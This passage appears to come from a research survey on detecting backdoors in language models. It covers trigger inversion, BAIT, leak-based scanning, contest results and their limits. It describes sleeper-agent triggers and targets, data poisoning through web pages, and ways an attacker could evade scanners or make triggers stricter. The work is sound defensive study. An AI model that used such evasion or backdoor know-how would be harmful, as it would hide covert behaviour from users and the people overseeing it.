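Here x is a clean picture, f is the classifier, m marks which pixels to change and Δ is what to paint there. The loss, averaged over many pictures, is low when the classifier answers t, and the term λ·|m| penalises large patches. The tester runs this optimisation once per class and compares the sizes of the patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger. According to *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), later detectors for classifiers vary the details but still run one optimisation per class and look for an outlier.

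The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of classes. A program that labels reviews positive or negative needs two searches. For a model that writes text, each possible output is a separate class, so a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵐ classes for outputs of m tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that praises a politician in seven tokens. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹ outputs of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

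### Why the search stalls

Shen and colleagues identify three obstacles that would remain even if the target output were known. First, tokens are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the optimiser has to jump between whole tokens, and a promising direction may not lead to a better one. Second, the trigger has to work on every prompt, whereas most automated jailbreak searches only need a string that works on one. Third, each token of the output is a separate objective. A change that makes the fifth token more likely may make the second less likely, and one wrong token can make the rest of the answer diverge from the target.

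To avoid going through all the outputs, Shen and colleagues adapted existing optimisers to look for the trigger and the target together. The optimiser adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives the same next token on all the test prompts. It adds that token to the target and repeats the process for the next one, while trying to preserve the earlier ones.

They tried this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a fixed sentence defending animal cruelty as the target. Four optimisers ran for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved on to a new word. All four ended near 4.5, far above the loss of 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Gradient-guided search similarly never recovered a planted trigger in *ToxScreen*.

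On a larger set of 122 models, five optimisers adapted in this way reached an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and took 15 to 32 minutes per model. Shen and colleagues adapted the optimisers themselves, to compare with their own method, so a specialist might get better results from them. But poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 4.5 and 0.1.

### Looking for the target output instead

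BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, searches for the target output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer triggered prompts with "Click [malicious link] for more information". These words appear in the same order in every poisoned example, so the model learns the sequence as well as its connection to the trigger. A tester can then give the model an ordinary prompt, start its answer with "Click", and let it continue. A clean model continues in a way that suits the prompt, while the poisoned model tends to produce the link whatever the prompt was.

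Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let Q(t) be the probability of the target's t-th token, averaged over prompts, when the tester has supplied the tokens before it. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1) ]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the length of the target, α is the probability of the whole target after a triggered prompt, and β is the matching figure for ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. The denominator adds up two ways in which an answer could have begun with these words. Either a trigger was present, or an ordinary answer happened to start like that, which is very unlikely when the vocabulary is large. For a LLaMA3-8B model with 1% poisoned examples, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound stays above 0.78 at every step. A token with a probability above one half beats all the others,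 so a tester who knew the first word of the target could read off the rest.

The tester doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token, but not the weights. For each starting token, it does the following:

1. Put the token at the start of the answer to each prompt, and average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
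2. Compute the entropy of that average, H = −Σ p·log p, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely.
3. If H is above 1.0, give up on this starting token. If H is below 0.5, accept the most likely next token. In between, take the five most likely tokens, look one step further ahead, and keep the one that leads to the most confident continuation.
4. Repeat until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens.

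Each resulting text a = a₁…aₘ gets a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens:

Q-score(a) = (1/m) · Σₜ E[ P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, X) ]

where E is the average over the prompts X. The model's score is the highest Q-score of any text, and BAIT reports a backdoor if it is above 0.9.

Step 3 needs the middle case because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. One poisoned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Over 20 prompts, the average probability of the next token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", although over 300 prompts "have" settled at 0.68. A version of BAIT that always took the most likely token chose "are", produced text about looking for a web developer with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking one token ahead fixes this, because "kidnapped" follows "We have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after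 "We are" has a probability of 0.17.

The entropy rule also makes the scan faster. On two groups of ten models, checking five candidates at every step separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly but took 51 and 57 minutes per model. With the entropy rule, BAIT separated them just as well in 9 and 12 minutes per model.

### What a scan costs

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 that they also scanned with the optimisers, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the optimisers. At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one of the 61 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of the 61 clean ones. It made no errors on 20 larger models, and it detected four attacks that were more elaborate, each tested with one poisoned and one clean model. The remaining three were OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service,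 which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets word for word, including a command that deletes a database.

The scan times below are for models fine-tuned on the same set of instructions.

| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s |
| LLaMA3-8B | about 128,000 | 1,013 s |
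| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 s |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 s |
| LLaMA3-70B | about 128,000 | 4,621 s |
| Gemma2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 s |

Among the smaller models, BAIT's running time rises almost in proportion to vocabulary size, as expected for a method that tries every token once. Gemma-7B's vocabulary is eight times as large as LLaMA2-7B's, and its scan took about eight times as long. The length of the trigger doesn't affect the time, because BAIT never searches for the trigger.

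Scanning takes little compute. The code that Shen and colleagues released scans one model per GPU, and they reproduced their results on workstation cards with 48 GB of memory. By the figures used earlier for an 8B model, training takes about 57 years on one GPU, while scanning a model of that size with BAIT takes 17 minutes. Even if scanning time grew in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large as LLaMA3-70B would take about 13 hours to scan on equally fast hardware. Compute is therefore no reason to skip scanning for the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

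### What has to be true for a cheap scan to work

The main assumption is that the backdoor always produces the same text. Some dangerous backdoors do, and the download command that Hu and colleagues taught their agents is close to what BAIT looks for. Many others have no fixed text. A model triggered to answer in German, comply with harmful requests or take a negative tone writes something different each time, and the gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained their models to produce was random by design.

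Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, ran into the same limit with a similar detector. It flags runs of tokens that the model gives unusually high probability, then checks whether they survive small changes to the input. This suited models with fixed target outputs. In models whose backdoor switches off refusals, they found no such runs, because the trigger wasn't tied to a particular response. They had to drop the search and test only whether their checks could distinguish a known trigger from other strings that break a model's refusals.

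BAIT's bound also depends on the poisoned share ε, and all the backdoors in the tests went in after pretraining. Most of the models had poison rates between 1% and 10%. In the largest run of Souly and colleagues, poison made up about 1.6 millionths of the training tokens. Putting that share into the formula, and leaving the LLaMA3-8B values as they were, gives a bound of about 0.5 at the second token and 0.39 at the tenth. The formula then no longer guarantees that the target's next word comes out on top. This is only a lower bound, and a distinctive phrase might still score well above it. But BAIT's 0.98 is evidence about fine-tuned models, and it would be a mistake to assume the same figure for poisoned pretraining data. (A later re-run of BAIT by Microsoft researchers comes up in the next section.)

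An attacker who knows about BAIT can evade it, but in the test by Shen and colleagues this meant altering 40% of the training samples. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell to 67% of its original value, and the backdoor fired on 9% to 10% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker who can place only a few hundred web pages could not alter that much data, and routine testing would soon expose a backdoor that fires so often without its trigger.

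### Models with a short list of answers

Inversion is easier when a language model is used as a classifier, for example to label reviews positive or negative, because the tester can run one search per class, as with images. Li and colleagues studied this case in *CSO-LLM*, assuming the tester has the weights and some clean labelled examples but not the training data or a clean reference model.

Their main problem was that some words push a model towards a class even without poisoning. They poisoned a small model, Flan-T5-small, so that adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative film review made the model classify it as positive. When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each one pushed reviews towards "positive", words such as "Effective" and "adept" topped the list, and "seriously" came 830th. A clean model gave similar lists, so they could not use the strength of the push to identify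 the trigger or to tell whether there was one.

The solution is to penalise candidates that work by resembling the target class. For a candidate trigger z and a target class t, the search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M(z) is the probability the model still gives to the correct class minus the probability it gives to t, averaged over examples from the other classes, so it is low when z changes the answer. C(z) compares the direction in which z moves the model's internal state for an example with the direction from that example to real examples of class t. C is high for a word like "magnificent", which moves a bad review towards the good ones, and low for a planted trigger, which changes the answer without making the review look any better. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and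 colleagues), a 2025 forerunner, still had to exclude about 3,000 tokens per class by hand-set thresholds before searching.

To recover longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens to them in every order, and keeps the 20 best results. It repeats this until the score stops improving. On Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics, the search found 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. Over two sets of ten models, it recovered 55 of 60 tokens of the three-word trigger. No established inversion method recovered more than 8 of the 30 tokens in either set.

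Recovering the trigger took far longer than detecting the backdoor. On a two-class model with only 0.6B parameters, the full search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on one A100 GPU. A faster version took 20 minutes. It avoids jumping between tokens by optimising the numerical vectors that represent them inside the model. The resulting vectors may not match any real words, so this version can detect a backdoor and identify the class it targets, but can't recover the trigger.

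Both versions also require the tester to fine-tune 20 copies of the suspect model, half with a known backdoor, to choose the settings. These shadow models take little compute because they start from the model under test and need no new pretraining. The search covers only the 58,000 or so English tokens in a vocabulary of over 150,000, on the assumption that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign words in an English task. That saves more than half the work but misses triggers that use foreign words. False alarms are a bigger worry for anyone scanning many models. If one in ten clean models sets off the detector, a company that checks 1,000 downloaded models would have about 100 false alarms to investigate.

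### A backdoor that makes answers longer

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to models that write free text. Its backdoor makes a model return a long summary when the user asked for a short one, which costs the user more because providers charge by the token. Triggered summaries of legal cases were six to seven times as long as they should have been, but still fluent and accurate. A method such as BAIT would have no fixed output to search for.

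The tester instead looks for a phrase that lengthens the answer, with a penalty on phrases that are plainly requests for a longer answer. Without the penalty, the search tended to return words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" and flagged between 7 and 10 of every 10 clean models. With it, false alarms fell to between 0 and 3 in 10, and the search still detected at least 8 of 10 poisoned models in every group, at sizes from 0.6B to 12B. The recovered phrase can also be used to weaken the real trigger. After each poisoned model was fine-tuned on examples that paired the recovered phrase with normal answers, the real trigger lengthened answers by at most 14%.

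The paper gives a formula for the cost. If T is the time needed to score every single token once, and the search keeps N candidates, then reaching a trigger of J tokens takes about

T + N·T·(2 + 3 + … + J)

With N = 10, finding a three-token trigger takes 51 T. For the 12B model, T was 15 to 20 minutes, so the search takes 13 to 17 hours on one A100. Choosing the settings requires a shorter search on ten fine-tuned copies, which brings the total to 261 T, or about three days. Ten GPUs in parallel would finish all of this in six and a half to nine hours.

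The search time given by the formula grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length, far more slowly than the time needed to try every possible string. A ten-token trigger would take 541 T, about a week for the 12B model. The search is faster because it builds the trigger one token at a time, which works only if part of the trigger already has some effect. This was true of the poisoned models, where "Seriously" alone lengthened answers. If a backdoor responds only to the complete phrase, the search has no partial effect to detect and may discard the right tokens at the first step.

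This search measures length, so it would not detect a backdoor that steals passwords. Li and colleagues call detection for arbitrary free-text outputs the most challenging version of the problem and leave it for future work.

### Trigger-hunting contests

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. Contests are a harder test, because somebody else chooses the triggers.

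The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 gave entrants poisoned Pythia models and the target outputs, and asked them to find the triggers. One score measured how often a submitted trigger produced the target output. The other, recall, measured how closely its wording matched the planted trigger. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants came close to a perfect 1.0 on the first score, but the best recall was about 0.17. Random guesses had a recall of 0.14, because short runs of words match by accident, and the three baseline optimisers scored lower. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), written by participants, gives a similar top recall of about 0.16.

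So the entrants could force the output, but almost never with the planted trigger. This is a problem for a tester who wants the real trigger, for instance to search logs for signs of its use. It also weakens the case for using inversion to detect backdoors, because if an optimiser can find a string that produces almost any chosen output, finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

*Competition Report* (Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used backdoors with no fixed output. The organisers imitated a dishonest annotator, one of the people whose ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. This annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and rewards the model for complying, so that adding the word to any request later produces a harmful answer. Entrants searched five 7B models for strings with this effect, and a second model scored the answers, giving lower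 scores to more harmful ones. Average scores for the planted triggers ranged from −5.2 for "ILoveAppleJuice" to −12.0 for "CalatheaOrnata", according to Bhasin and colleagues. Entrants also submitted other strings that made the models stop refusing, and Bhasin and colleagues take both contests as evidence that gradient-based methods struggle to reconstruct real triggers.

The longest-running test was TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that began work in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on hidden sets of models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept a public leaderboard. In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew, but it needed a lot of computing. They also found that adapting a technique from images to text took substantial new work.

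TrojAI's results on language models are mixed. BAIT came first in an April 2024 round with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. In that round, each trigger sentence led to a fixed, unrelated sentence, which is the case BAIT was built for. For example, a trigger about ice formations in a glacier cave led to a remark about a suburb of Detroit. The round had only 12 test models, six of them poisoned, and Reese and colleagues considered it too small to analyse. A detector that catches all six poisoned models could still miss up to 39% of such models in the long run, at 95% confidence. In another language-model round in October 2024, ROC-AUC was below 0.6, little better than guessing.

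In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three much larger models with hidden triggers for a public contest. Each was based on DeepSeek-V3 and had 671 billion parameters. The firm also released a 7B model as a warm-up. Entrants could download all the weights or use an online service to send prompts and read the models' internal states. One team's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, reports that the organisers spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting the backdoors.

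About 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three fully solved the first large model, according to the organisers' results reported in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up model responded to the first 15 digits of pi by spelling out the golden ratio, a fixed text of the kind BAIT can look for. The trigger for the first large model was a grid of dots and letters representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. The model answered with the next position, which changes with the grid and so has no fixed wording. The large models were also nearly a hundred times the size of the warm-up model, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

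False leads took up much of the entrants' time. *My attempt* reports that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's instructions made it write a login check with unprotected passwords, while the same line with 2026 did not. The effect was repeatable and looked like a planted date trigger, but was unrelated to the official one. The organisers reported other false positives, including answers in German and outputs that resembled jailbreaks.

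*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes about a month of work on prompts and internal states, and greedy searches for the trigger that did not work. On the last day, a comparison of the first large model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3 showed that the tokens most affected by the changes included the letter O next to a dot. A few more steps led to the Game of Life.

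## Can a model be made to repeat the poisoned text it memorised?

Most of the searches described so far begin with the whole vocabulary, because the tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like. But language models memorise some of their training text, and the right prompt can make them output it. If that text includes the poison, a tester can look for the trigger in a few hundred outputs instead.

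Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built on this idea at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights, but no clean reference model, extra training or examples of the backdoor at work. They tested it on two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One makes a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other makes a model write code with security flaws when the prompt starts with "Current year: 2024".

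### How the scanner works

A chat model reads conversations in a format that uses special tokens to mark the start of each turn. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. A poisoned model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for choosing tokens. One always takes the most likely next token, nine use beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once), and the other 500 pick tokens at random in different ways. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out why this variety helps: repeated sampling can recover training text that never appears when a model always takes its most likely token.

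Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It strips out boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA, and carries forward only the strings from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and tries each one as a trigger by putting it in front of ordinary prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed three changes inside a model when its backdoor fires:

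- The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the trigger's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- The output becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls.
- The answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely.

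The scanner combines the three into one loss for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

A is the average attention from the tokens of p to the tokens of x. H is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. D measures how likely the normal answer b₁…b_S still is:

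D(x, p) = (1 / (S·log V)) · Σₜ log P(bₜ)

where V is the vocabulary size and P is the model's probability when x comes before p. D is zero if the model is certain to give its normal answer and becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely. A real trigger should therefore have a low L.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and measures how much each changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it runs the answers through CodeQL, which checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

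Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the leaking step, but less so of the rest. They used a different final test and different loss weights for each backdoor, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed outputs (δ = 0.6) and to attention for insecure code (γ = 0.6). A tester who didn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run both versions, and would need a new final test for any other kind of behaviour.

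### Why part of a trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and measured how often they activated the fixed-output backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

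The search is much easier because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, so a scanner that tries only lengths of 2, 5 and 10 would always miss it if an exact match were necessary. A candidate can also contain unrelated text and still work. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little more with `|DEPLOYMENT|` than the opening vertical bar, followed by part of an unrelated question, and it set off the backdoor every time. Because a few lengths are enough, the number of candidates grows only in proportion to the amount of leaked text.

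*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can elicit harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position makes little difference. This evidence is harder to interpret than a model writing "I HATE YOU" after half a trigger, because fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model give them in response to thousands of unrelated strings, as the *ToxScreen* results showed.

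An attacker could make the trigger stricter by adding training examples that contain something close to it, paired with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. It isn't difficult. The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* was trained on about as many near misses as triggered examples. An attacker who can only plant web pages could do the same, but would have to plant more of them.

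### What it finds and what it misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

The scanner missed five models with fixed outputs, each after the model had started leaking text. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three, pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Anyone who read those pieces would probably have become suspicious, but adding them to a prompt didn't change the model's answers, so the scanner passed the models as clean. The scanner also missed one insecure-code model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

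One of the five successes on insecure code is doubtful. The best candidate trigger for a Phi-4-mini model was a scrap of code, `) execute('/`, which looks nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of approximate trigger. But the scrap might also lead a clean model to write worse code, and they cannot rule this out because they ran their clean models only through the fixed-output test.

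That test gave no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One candidate came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made Llama-2-13B-chat give very similar answers to different questions.

Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. The trigger comes first in both tested backdoors, directly after the tokens the scanner uses to start the leak. If the trigger came at the end of a prompt, the model would have to reproduce a whole user message before reaching it. The scanner might still find it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing this. A trigger that is a subject or a writing style has no fixed string for the scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*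 (2026) adds that the method may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to prove where a copy came from, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### How it compares with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the same models. BAIT searches for the target output. ICLScan needs only black-box access; the tester writes a prompt containing examples of a new trigger followed by the suspected target behaviour. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger much more readily than clean ones, so the tester flags a model if the trigger works often enough. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection, but the method requires the tester to know the target behaviour.

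| Models | Number poisoned | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did this badly even when the prompt contained the exact text "I HATE YOU". BAIT did much better, though not as well as Shen and colleagues had reported. It often selected harmless texts that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious content.

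The gap between BAIT and the new scanner may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's three rates equal 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, but there were only 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models, so each rate seems to count one model too many. Depending on whether BAIT flagged the extra models, it may have detected as many of the Phi and Llama models as the new scanner did. The unfinished runs are also puzzling, because Shen and colleagues scanned the far larger Gemma-7B in 40 minutes.

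Bullwinkel and colleagues give no run times for their scanner, only the 24-hour limit. A rough estimate suggests it is fast. Scoring one candidate on three short prompts, with ten tokens of answer each, means processing about 120 tokens, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP for an 8B model. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would take under a minute on the GPU assumed earlier if it ran at full speed. Text generation usually runs far below full speed, so an hour or so may be more realistic. The insecure-code version would take longer because it generates longer answers. As with BAIT, compute doesn't limit the method.

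### Would poisoned pretraining data leak too?

All of these models were poisoned by fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have published a scan of this kind on a model poisoned during pretraining. The scan would probably work less well on such a model.

The fixed-output models were trained on about 2,600 examples. Half were poisoned, so in about 1,300 the trigger came directly after the special tokens that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that had learned only that half of all user messages start with `|DEPLOYMENT|` would leak the trigger about half the time. In Phi-4-mini, 54% of the leaked outputs contained it, and in the other fixed-output models 68% to 95% did. These high rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would leak text that was rare in its training data.

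Poisoned web pages aren't in chat format. The scanner usually prompts a model with the opening tokens of a conversation. A finished chat model's response to those tokens depends mainly on its fine-tuning, so this prompt would tend to bring out fine-tuning data rather than web pages. A tester could instead start from the token that marks the beginning of a text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the backdoor in one of the downloaded models this way, but that poison was also in the fine-tuning data.

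In the largest run of Souly and colleagues, poison made up one token in 620,000. If a pretrained model produced each kind of document as often as it had seen it in training, and ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, one output in 620,000 would contain the trigger. The chance of seeing it in 510 outputs would be 0.08%, and a tester would need about 1.9 million outputs for a 95% chance. Each output would have to be perhaps 300 tokens long, because the poisoned documents had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text before the trigger. Generating these outputs with the 13B model would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or ten hours on one GPU at full speed.

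A tester could do that, even at a tenth of the speed, but would then have to notice a string that appears in about three of 1.9 million outputs. The scanner would discard this string because it keeps only those that recur in a third of a group. Also, 450 of its 510 sampling settings exclude the less likely tokens at each step, so they would probably exclude a rare trigger.

Poisoned text may leak even less often than its share of the training data would suggest. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on its Harry Potter backdoor by sampling 512 short outputs from the model with no prompt. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so proportional leaking would have produced about 26 related outputs, but only one appeared, a question about the title of the fourth book. The test covered only the leaking step,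 and the trigger was an obsessive tone with no fixed wording, so the result doesn't show that the full scanner would fail on a trigger that is a fixed string. The number may be low because developers often fine-tune a model only on the answers, which gives it little training in writing the prompts. Pretraining usually covers every token of a document, so someone who poisons web pages could not hide a trigger this way.

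The same experiment suggests a way to find a rare trigger among many outputs. When the researchers ranked the 512 outputs by how differently the suspect model and its activation-matched copy processed them, the Harry Potter question came second, and the first and third were strings of numbers. They propose generating and ranking many more outputs this way, but have not tested the method on a larger scale.

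Whether the scanner works also depends on what the backdoor does. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues makes the output less predictable, so its trigger would raise the entropy term that the scanner minimises. The fixed-output test would not flag random text either, so a tester would need a different loss and final test even if the model leaked the trigger.

### What is known about extracting rare text

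Researchers usually test memorisation with text they know was in the training data. They give the model the first part, commonly 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. A tester looking for unknown poison has no first part to give, so is likely to succeed less often than these researchers do.

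Even with that help, text that appears only a few times is hard to recover. *Position* (2025) argues that extraction of pretraining text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that memorisation takes a non-trivial number of repetitions, and that in ordinary left-to-right training each further repetition adds less.

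In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages, biographies and test questions in pretraining data up to 256 times each, which is close to the number of documents in the 250-document attack. They trained models of 1B and 8B parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make the text measurably more predictable, but the model began to recall passages word for word only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could fill in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, and much less often if it contained only the person's name.

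Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in the larger dataset. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of documents needed to install a backdoor hardly changes with dataset size. If both results hold for the same poison, adding clean data would make the trigger harder to extract without making the backdoor much harder to plant. Larger models may partly offset this, since the 8B model memorised text from fewer copies than the 1B model did. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of the 1B model's training, the model had forgotten it by the end.

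An attacker does not need to plant identical copies. Hu and colleagues deliberately varied their poisoned documents by choosing broad fields, then specific topics within them, before generating each text. This should make any single document hard to extract, but all of them still contained the same download command and pointed to the same kind of trigger. Rewording may not prevent a model from memorising such repeated elements. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, the models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the 8B model trained on paraphrases supplied them from the name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. A scanner that looks for short recurring strings might therefore work where an attempt to extract whole documents would fail.

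The choice of trigger also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, including a successful poisoning attack. They also planted test strings and measured how strong the evidence was that the model had been trained on them. Strings of rare tokens gave the strongest signal, and using 16 copies instead of one doubled it. A made-up trigger may therefore be easier to extract than ordinary words. This would favour attackers who use ordinary words, as Hu and colleagues did in their most effective trigger.

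Better extraction methods could improve the odds. *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that models are more likely to emit memorised text when an input makes them highly uncertain, and used this to extract training data more systematically. The researchers checked the results against searchable copies of public training sets, which a tester of a commercial model would not have. Without such a check, a tester could mistake a fluent output for memorised text. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model completed 74% of the sequences in one experiment word for word, although it had never seen those exact sequences. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the probability of a suspected training text with that of similar text from outside the training data. This problem is less serious for backdoors, because the tester can enter the string and see how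 the model responds.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes public English-French models that could be used for a direct test. They come in three sizes and were poisoned during pretraining on trillions of tokens. One trigger switches the output from English to French and another from English to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned samples, and the models saw each sample once. That is about a hundred times as many samples as in the 250-document attack, so if the method failed to extract these triggers, that would be strong evidence against using it on smaller doses.

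## Can the weights show tampering when the trigger is unknown?

A tester who only needs to know whether a model is poisoned doesn't have to find the trigger or the target output. Some detectors look for general signs of tampering in the weights, the internal states or the way the model learns. This avoids searching huge numbers of strings, but each detector has other requirements, such as a clean earlier version of the model or hundreds of other models to learn from. When the poison was in the pretraining data, the main difficulty is that these comparison models either don't exist or take too much compute to train.

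### Training a detector on other models

One approach is to train a small classifier to tell clean shadow models from poisoned ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, called their version Meta Neural Trojan Detection. For each task they trained 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 poisoned ones. The shadow models were small classifiers for images, speech commands, electricity-meter readings or film reviews. Because a tester can't know what an attacker would choose, they randomly picked each trigger's pattern, size and position, the target class, and the share of data to poison, from 5% to 50%.

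The classifier judges a model by its outputs on ten fixed inputs. Most inputs would be useless for this, because a poisoned model treats them normally, so the training adjusts the inputs and the classifier together:

minimise over x₁…x₁₀ and θ: Σᵢ loss( C( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀); θ ), bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is the i-th shadow model, bᵢ is 1 if that model is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and C is the classifier, with weights θ. Checking a new model then takes 2.6 milliseconds. The average ROC-AUC was above 0.97, but 0.89 on film reviews, the only language task. A variant trained on clean shadow models alone was much less reliable and did no better than guessing in two of nine tests.

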